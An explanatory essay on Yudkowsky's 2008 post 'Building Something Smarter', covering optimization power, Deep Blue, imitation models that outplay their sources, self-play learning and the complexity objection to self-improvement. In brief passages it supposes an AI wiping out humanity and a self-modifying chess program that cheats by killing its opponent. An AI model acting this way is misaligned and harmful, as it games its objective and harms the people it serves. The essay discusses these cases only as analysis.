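# Yudkowsky's "Building Something Smarter" and whether a mind can design a smarter mind

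## The 2008 post and its definition of intelligence

"Building Something Smarter" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He published it on 2 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argues that a mind can design something smarter than itself and that this is not a paradox. The designer only has to build a process that searches for better answers and judges them by a known standard, and need not know those answers in advance. His chief example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and played far better than its programmers.

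The essay continues a series of daily posts from 24 to 30 October 2008, in which Yudkowsky discussed what it means to call something intelligent. By November he was taking that vocabulary for granted. On 12 November, ten days after the essay, Hanson wrote the post that opens the book of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. The debate was a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the book in 2013.

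*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) omits the essay, probably because of its subject. Hanson's opening post concerns an imaginary company whose tools repeatedly improve one another, whereas the essay concerns a single act of design. The essay's date can't be the reason, because the book reprints exchanges from as early as June 2008 and its bibliography lists Yudkowsky's posts of 29 and 30 October.

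### Intelligence as a search

Yudkowsky begins by defining intelligence as a search through possible chains of cause and effect, across domains the searcher has learned, for actions that lead to futures the searcher ranks high in its preferences.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse, without needing numbers for how much better. For a chess player, the ranking is win, draw, loss. An onlooker who knows this ranking can predict something about a player whose moves he can't predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, posted on 25 October, Yudkowsky asks what he can mean by believing that Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster, since he plays too weakly to predict either man's next move and would make the same guess for both. He answers that the belief is about the end of the game, where he expects the final position to count as a win for Kasparov. Similarly,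 when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he is confident that they will end up at the airport even though he can't predict a single turn.

A commenter on that post objected that the definition would make gravity intelligent, since nobody can easily work out a pinball's path but everybody knows the ball will finish in the hole at the bottom. Another commenter replied that water under gravity never climbs a small rise to reach a longer drop beyond it. A chess player does something like this when she gives up her queen to force mate five moves later. She accepts a worse position now because she has followed the chain of cause and effect past the next step.

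A commenter also raised a harder case, the thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in. The commenter concluded that reaching a known end by unknown means isn't mysterious and is simply how control systems behave. That seems right, so a predictable outcome isn't enough by itself to show intelligence. The November definition is stricter. A thermostat compares one reading with one setting; it doesn't search through alternative actions, and it has learned nothing.

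The definition's remaining part is "across learned domains". In one of the June 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky observes that a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither could figure out how to build what the other builds. People can learn to build both. Deep Blue is closer to the beaver, and Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that its programmers had to supply the rules of chess because it could not have learned them by watching games. So Deep Blue, his main example of a smarter creation, meets the search part of his definition but not the learning part.

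The earlier posts also include efficiency, a condition he drops from the November wording. In *Optimization*, from September 2008, he suggested measuring what a system achieves and dividing by the resources it used. There is good reason to account for resources in some way because, as a commenter on that post pointed out, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if time and the number of attempts are unlimited. Hanson thought that dividing by "resources" made little sense, since a system's inputs are of many unlike kinds. He preferred an economist's production function, which relates output on a given task to each input separately, but he thought it would still be hard to decide which of the inputs to call intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that creative intelligence often consists of throwing out the old diagram of inputs and outputs. The disagreement matters a little for Deep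 Blue, which examined hundreds of millions of moves a second and may not have been smarter than Kasparov per unit of computation.

### Optimization power in bits

Behind the definition stands a quantity that Yudkowsky calls optimization power: how small a target a process hits among the possible outcomes. He set out the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power*, on 27 October. List the possible outcomes, and count how many of them are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the one it actually achieved. If there are N outcomes in all and n of them are that good, then

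optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits.

Suppose there are four equally likely options and somebody picks the best. Only one option in four is that good, and log₂ 4 is 2, so the choice is worth 2 bits. Picking the second best is worth 1 bit, since two of the four are at least that good, and picking the worst is worth nothing. Each further bit halves the target. In a chess position with 32 legal moves of which one wins, finding the winning move takes 5 bits. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. (The case of the four options comes up in the essay itself, where Yudkowsky applies it to an engineer who tests four designs.)

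The number depends on what would have happened without the optimizer. In the example, the four options were equally likely; if the best one would have come about half the time anyway, securing it counts as 1 bit instead of 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of proposals that starts with Yudkowsky's, therefore lists a default distribution as a separate ingredient, alongside the actions and the preferences. Measuring optimization also requires knowing the preferences. Hanson commented under the September post that any behaviour might count as optimizing something unless there is some restriction on which preferences are plausible. Yudkowsky replied that attributing a preference is justified when it helps to predict outcomes before they occur. Attributing to a lottery a preference for last week's winning numbers, for example, does not help to predict next week's.

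Several commenters complained that the measure doesn't account for effort. One imagined two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with many, and asked whether a climber that finds the highest peak among many isn't more powerful than one that merely walks up the only slope. By the formula, the two can score the same. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that he was measuring how rare the result is, and that how hard it is to find depends on the kind of search.

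Two days later, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he also admitted that nobody can measure optimization power on a real-world problem. The argument in the 2 November essay would fail if it depended on such measurements, but it mostly depends on a comparison. A program and its programmer playing the same game face the same possible positions and have the same goal, so one can ask which of them reaches winning positions more reliably without counting the positions. The lack of measurements would be a problem when comparing a chess program with a civil engineer.

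### The tape recorder

Yudkowsky rejects the idea of AI as a tape recorder of thought, a machine that can only play back what its programmers put into it. He had already argued against it in late 2007 in *Artificial Addition*, a parable about people who add by instinct, much as we see by instinct, without knowing how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain a table of sums that experts have typed in by hand, such as seven plus six equals thirteen, for numbers between zero and one hundred. The calculators show an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Philosophers conclude that machines only simulate addition. Engineers want more stored sums, a calculator that can collect sums from the Web, or one with as much computing power as a brain.

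Nobody in the parable looks for the procedure. An addition table for the numbers up to one hundred needs about ten thousand entries, and one for the numbers up to one thousand needs about a million. The schoolroom rule of adding digit by digit and carrying stays the same length however large the numbers grow. Yudkowsky calls the process that produces answers the generator, and in the parable it remains in the experts' heads while the calculators store only answers it produced earlier. If all machines were like this, the puzzle about smarter creations would be real, because every answer in the table would be one that some expert already had.

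Yudkowsky blames three ideas for this view of machines. The first is a stereotype of intelligence as book learning, in which a clever person memorizes disconnected facts in class and repeats them. The second is the saying that machines do only what they are told. He thinks it confuses designing the laws by which a system works with controlling its output moment by moment. The engineer who builds an adding circuit determines how digits carry, but she never tells it that 4,519 and 2,886 make 7,405, and she may not know the sum herself. The third is a kind of reductionism on which a computer is "mere transistors" or can only remix what is already there. He notes that, by the same reasoning, Shakespeare merely regurgitated the alphabet his teachers taught him.

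Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people hold the view for these reasons, but his commenters found some signs of it. One saw the same mistake in the computer vision of the time, where researchers trained a system on pictures of an object from many angles and then matched new pictures against the stored ones. This works for flat objects like book covers but badly for chairs, whose appearance changes too much as the viewer moves. Another brought up Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorized openings are useless. He had read in an encyclopedia article that chess programs are much weaker at it because they rely so heavily on their opening books. Yet in 2005 the program Shredder won both of its Chess960 games against the grandmaster Zoltán Almási. Two games are weak evidence of relative strength, but a program that relied only on memorized openings would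 not have won either game.

### The quarrel over the word

Other readers objected only to the name. A commenter called Brian told Yudkowsky to stop calling "this 'steering the future' stuff" intelligence, because almost nobody else used the word that way. He thought the concept was one of several useful ways to analyse a system, like working out its costs and benefits, but that this didn't justify the name. He wrote that he found money more useful than mud, but did not call his money mud. In his view, people may lack a precise definition of intelligence, but they roughly agree on examples. He thought they would not call rocks, trees or apple pies intelligent, nor a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that pursues nothing except making paperclips.

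That last example drew the most resistance. Two commenters answered that a powerful paperclip maximizer would plainly be intelligent, however narrow its goal. Another, Carey, asked how anyone could appeal to a settled meaning when the experts had none, and compared the proposal to defining flight by aerodynamics even if an older notion of flight had included the planets. Brian replied that nobody seriously says that planets fly, and that balloons would be a closer comparison. I think most readers would say Brian had the better argument there, since balloons do fly and a definition that excluded them would change the word's meaning. Carey had a stronger case about the lack of a settled meaning, since *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's post of 29 October, opens with a catalogue of 71 definitions that the AI researcher Shane Legg had collected.

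Ordinary usage seems to require breadth. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called the machine unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could win a game of chess but could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game afterwards. He rejected the more common argument that a program which only searches through millions of move sequences shows no intelligence at all. Yudkowsky had once been harsher. In a 1999 email, *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, he wrote that the machine's feat "cannot be compared to cognition" and attributed its victory to brute force. By October 2008 he was using "optimization process" for anything that steers towards a target, including natural selection, and reserving "intelligence" for optimization processes that are efficient and work across domains.

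The essay's title depends on what "smarter" means. If the word implies breadth, then Deep Blue was not smarter than its programmers, and the essay has no actual example of a smarter creation, only of one that was better at a single task. The definition does not change what the programmers achieved. They built something that steered a chess game towards victory far better than they could. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his September post, *Optimization*, with an extreme case: if an AI wiped out humanity, its victims would be just as dead even if they had insisted that it was not really intelligent. The November essay contains no argument about danger.

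Yudkowsky concludes modestly, hoping that a reader who thinks of intelligence as steering will find it "more imaginable that you could build something smarter than yourself". A commenter, Silas, asked for the specific process by which one would build something smarter in a general sense, which the essay does not give. Yudkowsky also does not discuss there how long the step would take, or whether the new mind could design a better one. A machine can outperform people at a task without being able to design anything, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess.

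## Why a chess program can outplay its programmers

Yudkowsky's case for a smarter creation rests on chess. The argument is spread over several paragraphs of the essay and is easier to examine as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can store a good move for every chess position, because there are far too many positions.
2. Even if programmers could store their own best move for every position, the resulting program would play no better than they do.
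3. A program that searches for winning moves can find moves its programmers could not have found.
4. Deep Blue was such a program, and it played far better than its programmers.
5. Therefore a creation can exceed its creator.

The fourth premise is enough by itself to establish the conclusion, since whatever has happened is possible. Yudkowsky makes this point to anyone who finds the result paradoxical. The other premises explain how it could happen, so they matter for judging whether it could happen outside chess.

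Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues sampled a million games from each of several collections of amateur play. Most positions between about the sixteenth move and the endgame occurred only once. A stored list of moves would therefore run out in the middle of almost every game.

The second premise depends on where the stored moves come from. Chess programs use tables to play certain endgames perfectly, better than any human. A computer fills in those tables by working backwards from checkmate, so the stored moves also come from a search.

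### How Deep Blue found its moves

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM, which had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess. The program tried its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and so on. It scored each position where it stopped. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself, to find the first move that led to the best result.

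During the 1997 match the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. At that speed it would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, which would take a person looking at one position a second more than 700 years. A three-minute search covered all lines of play to a depth of about twelve moves, counting both players' moves, and followed some forcing lines much further.

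The scores came from an evaluation function, a formula that rated a position by more than 8,000 features such as king safety, trapped pieces and pawn structure. A programmer can easily write a rule that a missing rook is bad, even if she can't see that a quiet move now will win a rook six moves later. The search applies her rule to positions she would never have reached in her head, so it can find moves that she could not.

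Some of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people who played much better than its programmers. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, beat a small version of the machine 2–0 before its first match with Kasparov. Campbell and colleagues say this convinced them that he would make an excellent consultant. Kasparov won the first match, in 1996, by 4–2. The team then redesigned the evaluation function, adding features to address problems they had seen in the Kasparov games and in test games against Benjamin. They also drew on a database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by 3.5–2.5.

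This help weakens the example a little. Comparing Deep Blue only with its programmers is misleading because they were not the source of all its chess knowledge, and the moves it took from grandmaster games were recordings of the kind Yudkowsky criticizes. Still, no contributor, including Benjamin, was a rival of Kasparov's. Deep Blue exceeded each of its creators, though they were a team with expert advice and not a single mind. A narrow win over six games can't establish that it was better than Kasparov, but the argument only needs it to have been better than the people who made it.

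### What the builder can still predict

Someone who builds a program to find better answers than their own has to accept not knowing those answers in advance. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its move in every position, they could have played those moves themselves and been just as strong. In principle they could have worked through the program by hand, but each move would have taken 700 years.

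The programmers could still predict that the program's moves would tend to lead to a win. They had a criterion of goodness, a test for recognizing a good answer without knowing it in advance. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pachinko machine, in which a ball bounces down through pins. Someone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out where the ball will probably end up, but an onlooker guessing Kasparov's individual moves can't predict the result without also knowing that he is trying to win.

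Checkmate is an exact test of a finished game, but Deep Blue had to choose moves in the middle of a game using its scores, which were only its builders' estimates of what leads to a win. Such estimates can omit important features. For example, the hardware of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognize "bishops of opposite color", which make a draw much more likely. Campbell and colleagues report that the team patched this and similar gaps in software, which slowed the machine and caused oddities in its search.

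Yudkowsky sums up the builder's situation with a maxim from Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with him on AI: we never run a computer program unless we know an important fact about its output but don't know the output itself. A commenter, Tim Tyler, replied that people also run programs to get things done. For example, he would write a short script to print the numbers from 1 to 100 down the side of a page, even though he would know the output, because a computer and a printer are faster and neater than he is.

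Other commenters tried to defend the maxim by finding something unknown in the printout, such as the exact arrangement of its atoms or the sensation of looking at it. Yudkowsky joked that a script that only repeats a fixed sequence could also be called a tape recorder instead of a program. Tyler answered that the maxim is about the output, not the sensations it produces, and that most people would say they know what a program that computes the square root of 81 will print.

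Tyler was right that "never" is too strong, but his examples are all programs that people run to do a job. The maxim still holds for programs that people run to get an answer, and the chess argument depends only on those. People who run such a program must not already have the answer, since otherwise they would have no reason to run it. They must also know something about the answer in advance to have a reason to trust what the program gives them.

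### Whether the builders are as good by definition

Someone could accept all this and still argue that humans must be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue because humans built it. Yudkowsky calls this a "nitwit sophistry". He answers that, by the same reasoning, proteins would have to match human intelligence, evolution would have to work at the speed of human thought, and the laws of physics would have to be good at chess.

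His examples work because the retort attributes a product's ability to its producer and gives no reason to stop at the programmers. Natural selection produced the programmers, and the laws of physics produced natural selection. If all of them are good at chess, we can no longer use "good at chess" to predict who would win a game. The retort would be harmless if it only meant that the programmers deserve credit for the victory, but Kasparov would have beaten them easily if they had played without their machine.

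Yudkowsky adds that Kasparov himself exceeded what made him. Evolution produced a brain that could learn, and Kasparov used it to find chess moves that were not encoded in his DNA.

### When an imitator beats its sources

The second premise, that a program trained on recorded moves can play no better than the people who made them, is false as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues tested it, in effect, by training small language models to imitate weak chess players. Each model had 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The researchers never gave the models the rules or showed them a board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500.

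Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from. The researchers call it transcendence when a model trained to imitate several sources outperforms the best of them.

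The two successful models did this only at a low sampling temperature. Such a model gives each possible continuation a probability. At temperature 1 it picks at random according to those probabilities, and near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. The two models reached their ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that plain imitation, at temperature 1, cannot beat the best source. Suppose there are k players, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and the model has unlimited data. A perfect imitator then plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities. If R stands for the expected quality of play, the imitator's quality is an average too:

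R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ.

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the imitator is at best equal to the best player.

Lowering the temperature changes this because the model then chooses the most likely move more often, which works like a vote among the players. Suppose two players each find the right move 45 per cent of the time. When they go wrong, the first always moves her queen and the second always moves a pawn. If their choices are averaged, the right move has a probability of 45 per cent and each mistake has 27.5 per cent. A model that samples from this average is right 45 per cent of the time, like the players, but one that always takes the most likely move is right every time. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, compare this to a beginner who sits in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players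 and plays the move they shout loudest. This helps him because most of them will not make the same blunder at the same moment.

The vote helps mainly in a few critical positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lowest temperature raised the 1000-capped model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The researchers suspect the 1500-capped model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. They found that better players vary less in the moves they choose, so a vote has fewer scattered errors to cancel.

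Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on even a single player can beat that player if she knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. So a programmer who recorded many of her own choices in each position could make a program that outplays her by always playing her most frequent move. This contradicts the second premise but supports the conclusion by adding another way for a creation to exceed its creator. However, choosing the most frequent move can't find a move that hardly any of the recorded players would make, whereas Deep Blue's search could. The researchers say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

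In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways for an imitator to outperform the experts it imitates. They trained language models on texts about invented people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only part of the truth. The first experiment reproduced the voting effect, which they call skill denoising. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

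In skill selection, the experts write mostly about what they know. A lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes on a subject will tend to imitate someone who knows it. The proof about averages no longer applies, because it assumed every source was equally likely to speak in every situation. With enough experts, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

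Skill generalization is the hardest of the three, because no expert knows the answer. One expert might know who wrote a certain book and another where that author was born, and the model has to combine these facts to give the author's birthplace. It got 34 per cent of such questions right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60 per cent when it could write out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each half. They leave a fourth possibility, skill discovery, outside their framework.

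### Beyond chess

Chess suits Yudkowsky's argument unusually well because its rules are fully known, a program can list every legal move, and checkmate determines the winner. James, a commenter on the essay, wrote that an AI could be made to learn the rules, but he wondered when anyone would bet their life that it hadn't missed something obscure.

Mathematics has a far larger space of possible moves, but it still has an exact test of success, the valid proof. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a row gives n − 1 pairs. The best arrangement previously known, a rescaled square grid, gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the extra part of the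 exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. It did this by replacing the number system behind the grid with richer ones from algebraic number theory.

OpenAI's staff were in a similar position to Deep Blue's programmers. They could not have written down the proof in advance, but they knew what would count as one. They still needed help checking the argument, so they asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the relevant number theory. Litt and eight others wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simplified proof verified by humans. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language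 in which a computer can check every step. That version assumes two older theorems without proving them.

Most experts believed Erdős was right, so a vote among them would have given the wrong answer. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, says that to find the construction, a human would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith that the old grid could be generalized, and enough knowledge of a specialized part of number theory. Few people had all four. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. The result therefore looks rather like skill generalization, in which a model combines knowledge that different specialists hold. But it isn't a clean test of imitation, because companies also train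 reasoning models by methods other than imitation.

Timothy Gowers, also writing in the companion paper, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. He guesses that the hints for this result would be fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample." AI may therefore have an advantage on problems that mainly require patience and wide knowledge. But he expects the advantage to spread, and bets that AI will soon solve many problems where its success is harder to attribute to those strengths.

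Many tasks have no test like checkmate or a valid proof. People have no agreed way to check whether a company has the right strategy or a school has the right curriculum, and the results may take years to appear. Yudkowsky's third premise gives a reason to think that people will find it harder to build something better than themselves at such tasks. Without an exact criterion for success, the builders of a search program must rely on estimates, as Deep Blue's builders did for positions in the middle of a game.

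However, a builder doesn't need a separate criterion for every skill. Natural selection produced Kasparov's brain by favouring whatever helped his ancestors survive and have children, without ever selecting for chess. Likewise, nobody had trained OpenAI's general-purpose model specifically for mathematics. So if a system's makers improve it on tasks they can check, it may also surpass them at tasks they can't, but it would be much harder for them to tell.

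## Whether the improvement comes from thought, testing or outside information

Yudkowsky argues that when people build something smarter than themselves, nearly all the optimization happens as they think of designs worth testing. He rejects the explanation that they only need to recognize a good answer, so that they can make several designs, test them and keep the best. If an engineer tests four promising designs and one works best, her choice adds at most 2 bits of optimization power. Everything else that makes that design good must have come from her "abstract thought".

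Yudkowsky compares her to Einstein, who must already have had most of the evidence for general relativity when he chose it as a theory worth testing. There are so many possible theories that most have to be ruled out before an experiment confirms one. Similarly, most ways of putting metal and rubber together don't make a car.

### What repeated selection adds

The arithmetic is right for a single round, but an engineer can repeat the selection. Suppose she tests four variants of the winner, then four variants of the new winner, and continues for twenty rounds. Each round can add 2 bits, for a total of up to 40. Someone choosing at random in every round would do as well only about once in 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, attempts. The engineer needs only 80 tests. If she had instead made 80 designs at the start and picked the best, she would have gained log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits.

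The larger figure depends on the engineer's gains accumulating, so a change that helped in one round must go on helping after later changes. Suppose a lock has twenty dials, each with four positions. Someone who hears a click whenever a dial is right can keep that setting and open the lock in at most 80 tries, while someone who learns only whether the whole lock opens may need about a trillion. The engineer's tests must also rank the variants correctly, and every round must offer something better than the last winner. If the tests are noisy, or if no small change can improve the design further, the total will be lower.

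Yudkowsky was writing about a final test of finished designs, so repeated testing doesn't refute him. But the designs may already have been through many rounds of testing, which makes it harder to credit everything before the final test to thought. Deep Blue's builders, for example, redesigned its evaluation function after it lost to Kasparov in 1996.

A commenter on the essay made a broader objection. He argued that people today are much better than their ancestors at some problems, despite having the same psychology, because of culture, which people build up by testing. A car designer, for example, relies on "a mountain of tests" of tensile strength, melting point, toxicity, air resistance and the accuracy of wind tunnel simulations, few of which the designer did himself.

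Most of those tests give the designer facts rather than select between designs. Measuring the strength of a steel, for example, gives a car designer a fact that he could not have worked out by reasoning alone and can use in every later design. Yudkowsky's figure of 2 bits doesn't include this kind of testing.

Yudkowsky also criticizes people who hold, almost as a religious principle, that nobody can know a design will work before testing it. He sees the principle as a guard against overlooked flaws, optimism and self-deception, but says that in theory one can clearly have a "pretty damn good idea" in advance. In *[SEQ RERUN] Building Something Smarter*, a 2012 discussion of the essay, a reader objected that having a good idea is different from knowing, and called this part of an otherwise successful argument a failure. Another reader replied that the difference is only between certainty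 and near-certainty. That seems right, since a test doesn't give certainty either.

The first reader had a better point about what tests are for. They often help us decide whether to trust the best attempt, keep working on it or give up. An engineer with only one bridge design isn't choosing between designs, so by Yudkowsky's count a load test adds nothing, but she would still be reckless to open the bridge without it.

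### Ashby's chess player

People were asking whether a machine could outplay its maker decades before Deep Blue. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) said that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Two years later W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote an article on the question, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) also lists a talk Ashby gave on the mechanical chess player at a conference in March 1952.

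Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could develop better judgement than its designer had put into it, so he excluded wins by brute analysis, in which the machine merely calculates further ahead than its designer can. Deep Blue is therefore a poor example, since it won largely by calculation.

He proposed that the machine randomly vary how it plays and keep or discard each variation according to the results. The designer then needs to know who won, but not what good strategy is. Natural selection works in much the same way. The scheme is also the same as the twenty-round example, except that the variations come from chance instead of the engineer's ideas.

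Matt Mahoney, a programmer, suggested something similar a few months before Yudkowsky's essay on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He had started a discussion there with *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the systems that do the improving. In one model he considered, a program makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. He saw that a random change might produce a copy that cheats, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. He also noted that the improvement would stop once the programs had solved chess.

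Random variation is also slow. A win-or-lose result carries at most 1 bit of information, so a machine that learns only from results needs at least 40 games to gain 40 bits. In practice it would need far more, because most random changes to a complicated strategy make it worse and a single win may be luck.

### From Samuel's checkers program to trained models

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found a way for a computer to learn more from each game of checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

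The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted terms, such as control of the centre. During training it played as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, then adjusted its weights to bring the first closer to the second, so it could learn during a game as well as from the result. Beta kept its weights fixed, but took over Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had done badly in about three games, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case it was stuck where no small change could help.

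Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly at the start of its first series of 28 games. By the end, people described it as a better-than-average player, though it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel refused to give it standard openings or other expert advice on how to play.

However, much of the program's progress depended on Samuel's thinking. It scored positions using 16 terms at a time, which it chose from a list of 38 that he had supplied. He had tried abstract ways of scoring positions without the usual checkers concepts, and none worked. He also fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent, because this defined the program's goal. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have learned to lose its pieces. When bad play by its opponents misled the program, Samuel changed the learning rule. He wanted it to invent its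 own terms, but said nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this.

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, no longer needed such a list. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe giving it the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The program ran 1,600 simulations per position, guided by the network, and this search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its guesses closer to the moves the search selected and its estimates closer to the game's actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger.

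After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games and had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later played some new ones more often.

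This comes close to what Ashby asked for. AlphaGo Zero does use search, but it learned to judge positions from its own games, and its makers could not have supplied that judgement. The results of those games alone could provide up to 4.9 million bits of information, compared with 2 bits for choosing the best of four designs.

The engineers' thought still mattered a great deal. To measure how much the network's design contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four versions on the same games, one for each combination of an older or newer option in two design choices. Each newer option added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By the usual formula, a player with the combined lead of about 1,200 points should win about 999 games in 1,000. Yet choosing the best of four networks supplies only 2 bits of information, whether the winner is slightly or enormously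 better than the others.

The engineers' ideas also applied to games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applies a similar method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without adding knowledge of either game beyond the rules. Deep Blue's builders, by contrast, had spent years on features useful only for chess.

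Today's language models take this further. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers choose the network's structure, the data and the training method. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the results. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and engineers mostly can't tell from them what the model will be able to do.

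The 2008 claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Engineers still have to think of a process that learns and a criterion for it to learn from, and without good ideas they could test indefinitely without making progress. But for a trained model, it is no longer true that almost everything comes from thought before testing starts, because training produces most of the model's particular skills. The essay has also proved too optimistic about knowing in advance which designs will work. Developers may be fairly sure that a larger model will be better overall, but they usually have to test it to find out what it can do.

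If anything, this strengthens the conclusion that a creation can exceed its creator, because the builders need to understand less about the skill they want it to have.

### The complexity objection

Some critics think such improvement must depend on outside information. Mahoney's list of arguments against self-improvement began with the claim that no computer program can output a program more complex than itself. Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in *Complexity and Intelligence*, posted on 3 November 2008, the day after "Building Something Smarter".

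The objection uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given pattern. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them. If a program p takes no input and outputs another program q, then

K(q) ≤ length of p + c,

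where K(q) is the complexity of q and c is a small constant. This holds because p is already a recipe for q. Anyone who wants to produce q can run p, and c covers the instructions for doing so. A closed system, one that receives nothing from outside, therefore can't make its successors much more complex than itself. If greater intelligence requires greater complexity, it can't make them much more intelligent either.

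The inequality is correct, but AlphaGo Zero shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Its training used the rules of Go, a learning program and random numbers. A computer can generate suitable random numbers from a short starting value, and a short program could then reproduce the whole training run, including the final network. By this measure, the final network would be hardly more complex than the material it started from. Yet training took it from random moves to beating the program that beat Lee Sedol. The 4.9 million games added almost no complexity because their results already followed from the starting program, but nobody could have known those results without playing the games.

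Yudkowsky distinguishes a mind's complexity, in the mathematical sense, from its ability. Adding random bits to a mind raises its complexity as fast as anything can, but it won't make the mind any better at mathematics. A small program can also produce something very capable. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints out the winner. The winner might be very intricate, but its complexity could hardly exceed the program's. He also supposes that a 400-bit program might generate a universe in which a civilization arises and spreads between galaxies. A single human brain would be far less powerful than that civilization despite being far more complex.

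Another version of the objection uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve it for all programs, and one that solves it for every program up to a certain size must have a complexity of at least roughly that size. This may suggest that a mind can become better at mathematics by taking in complexity from outside.

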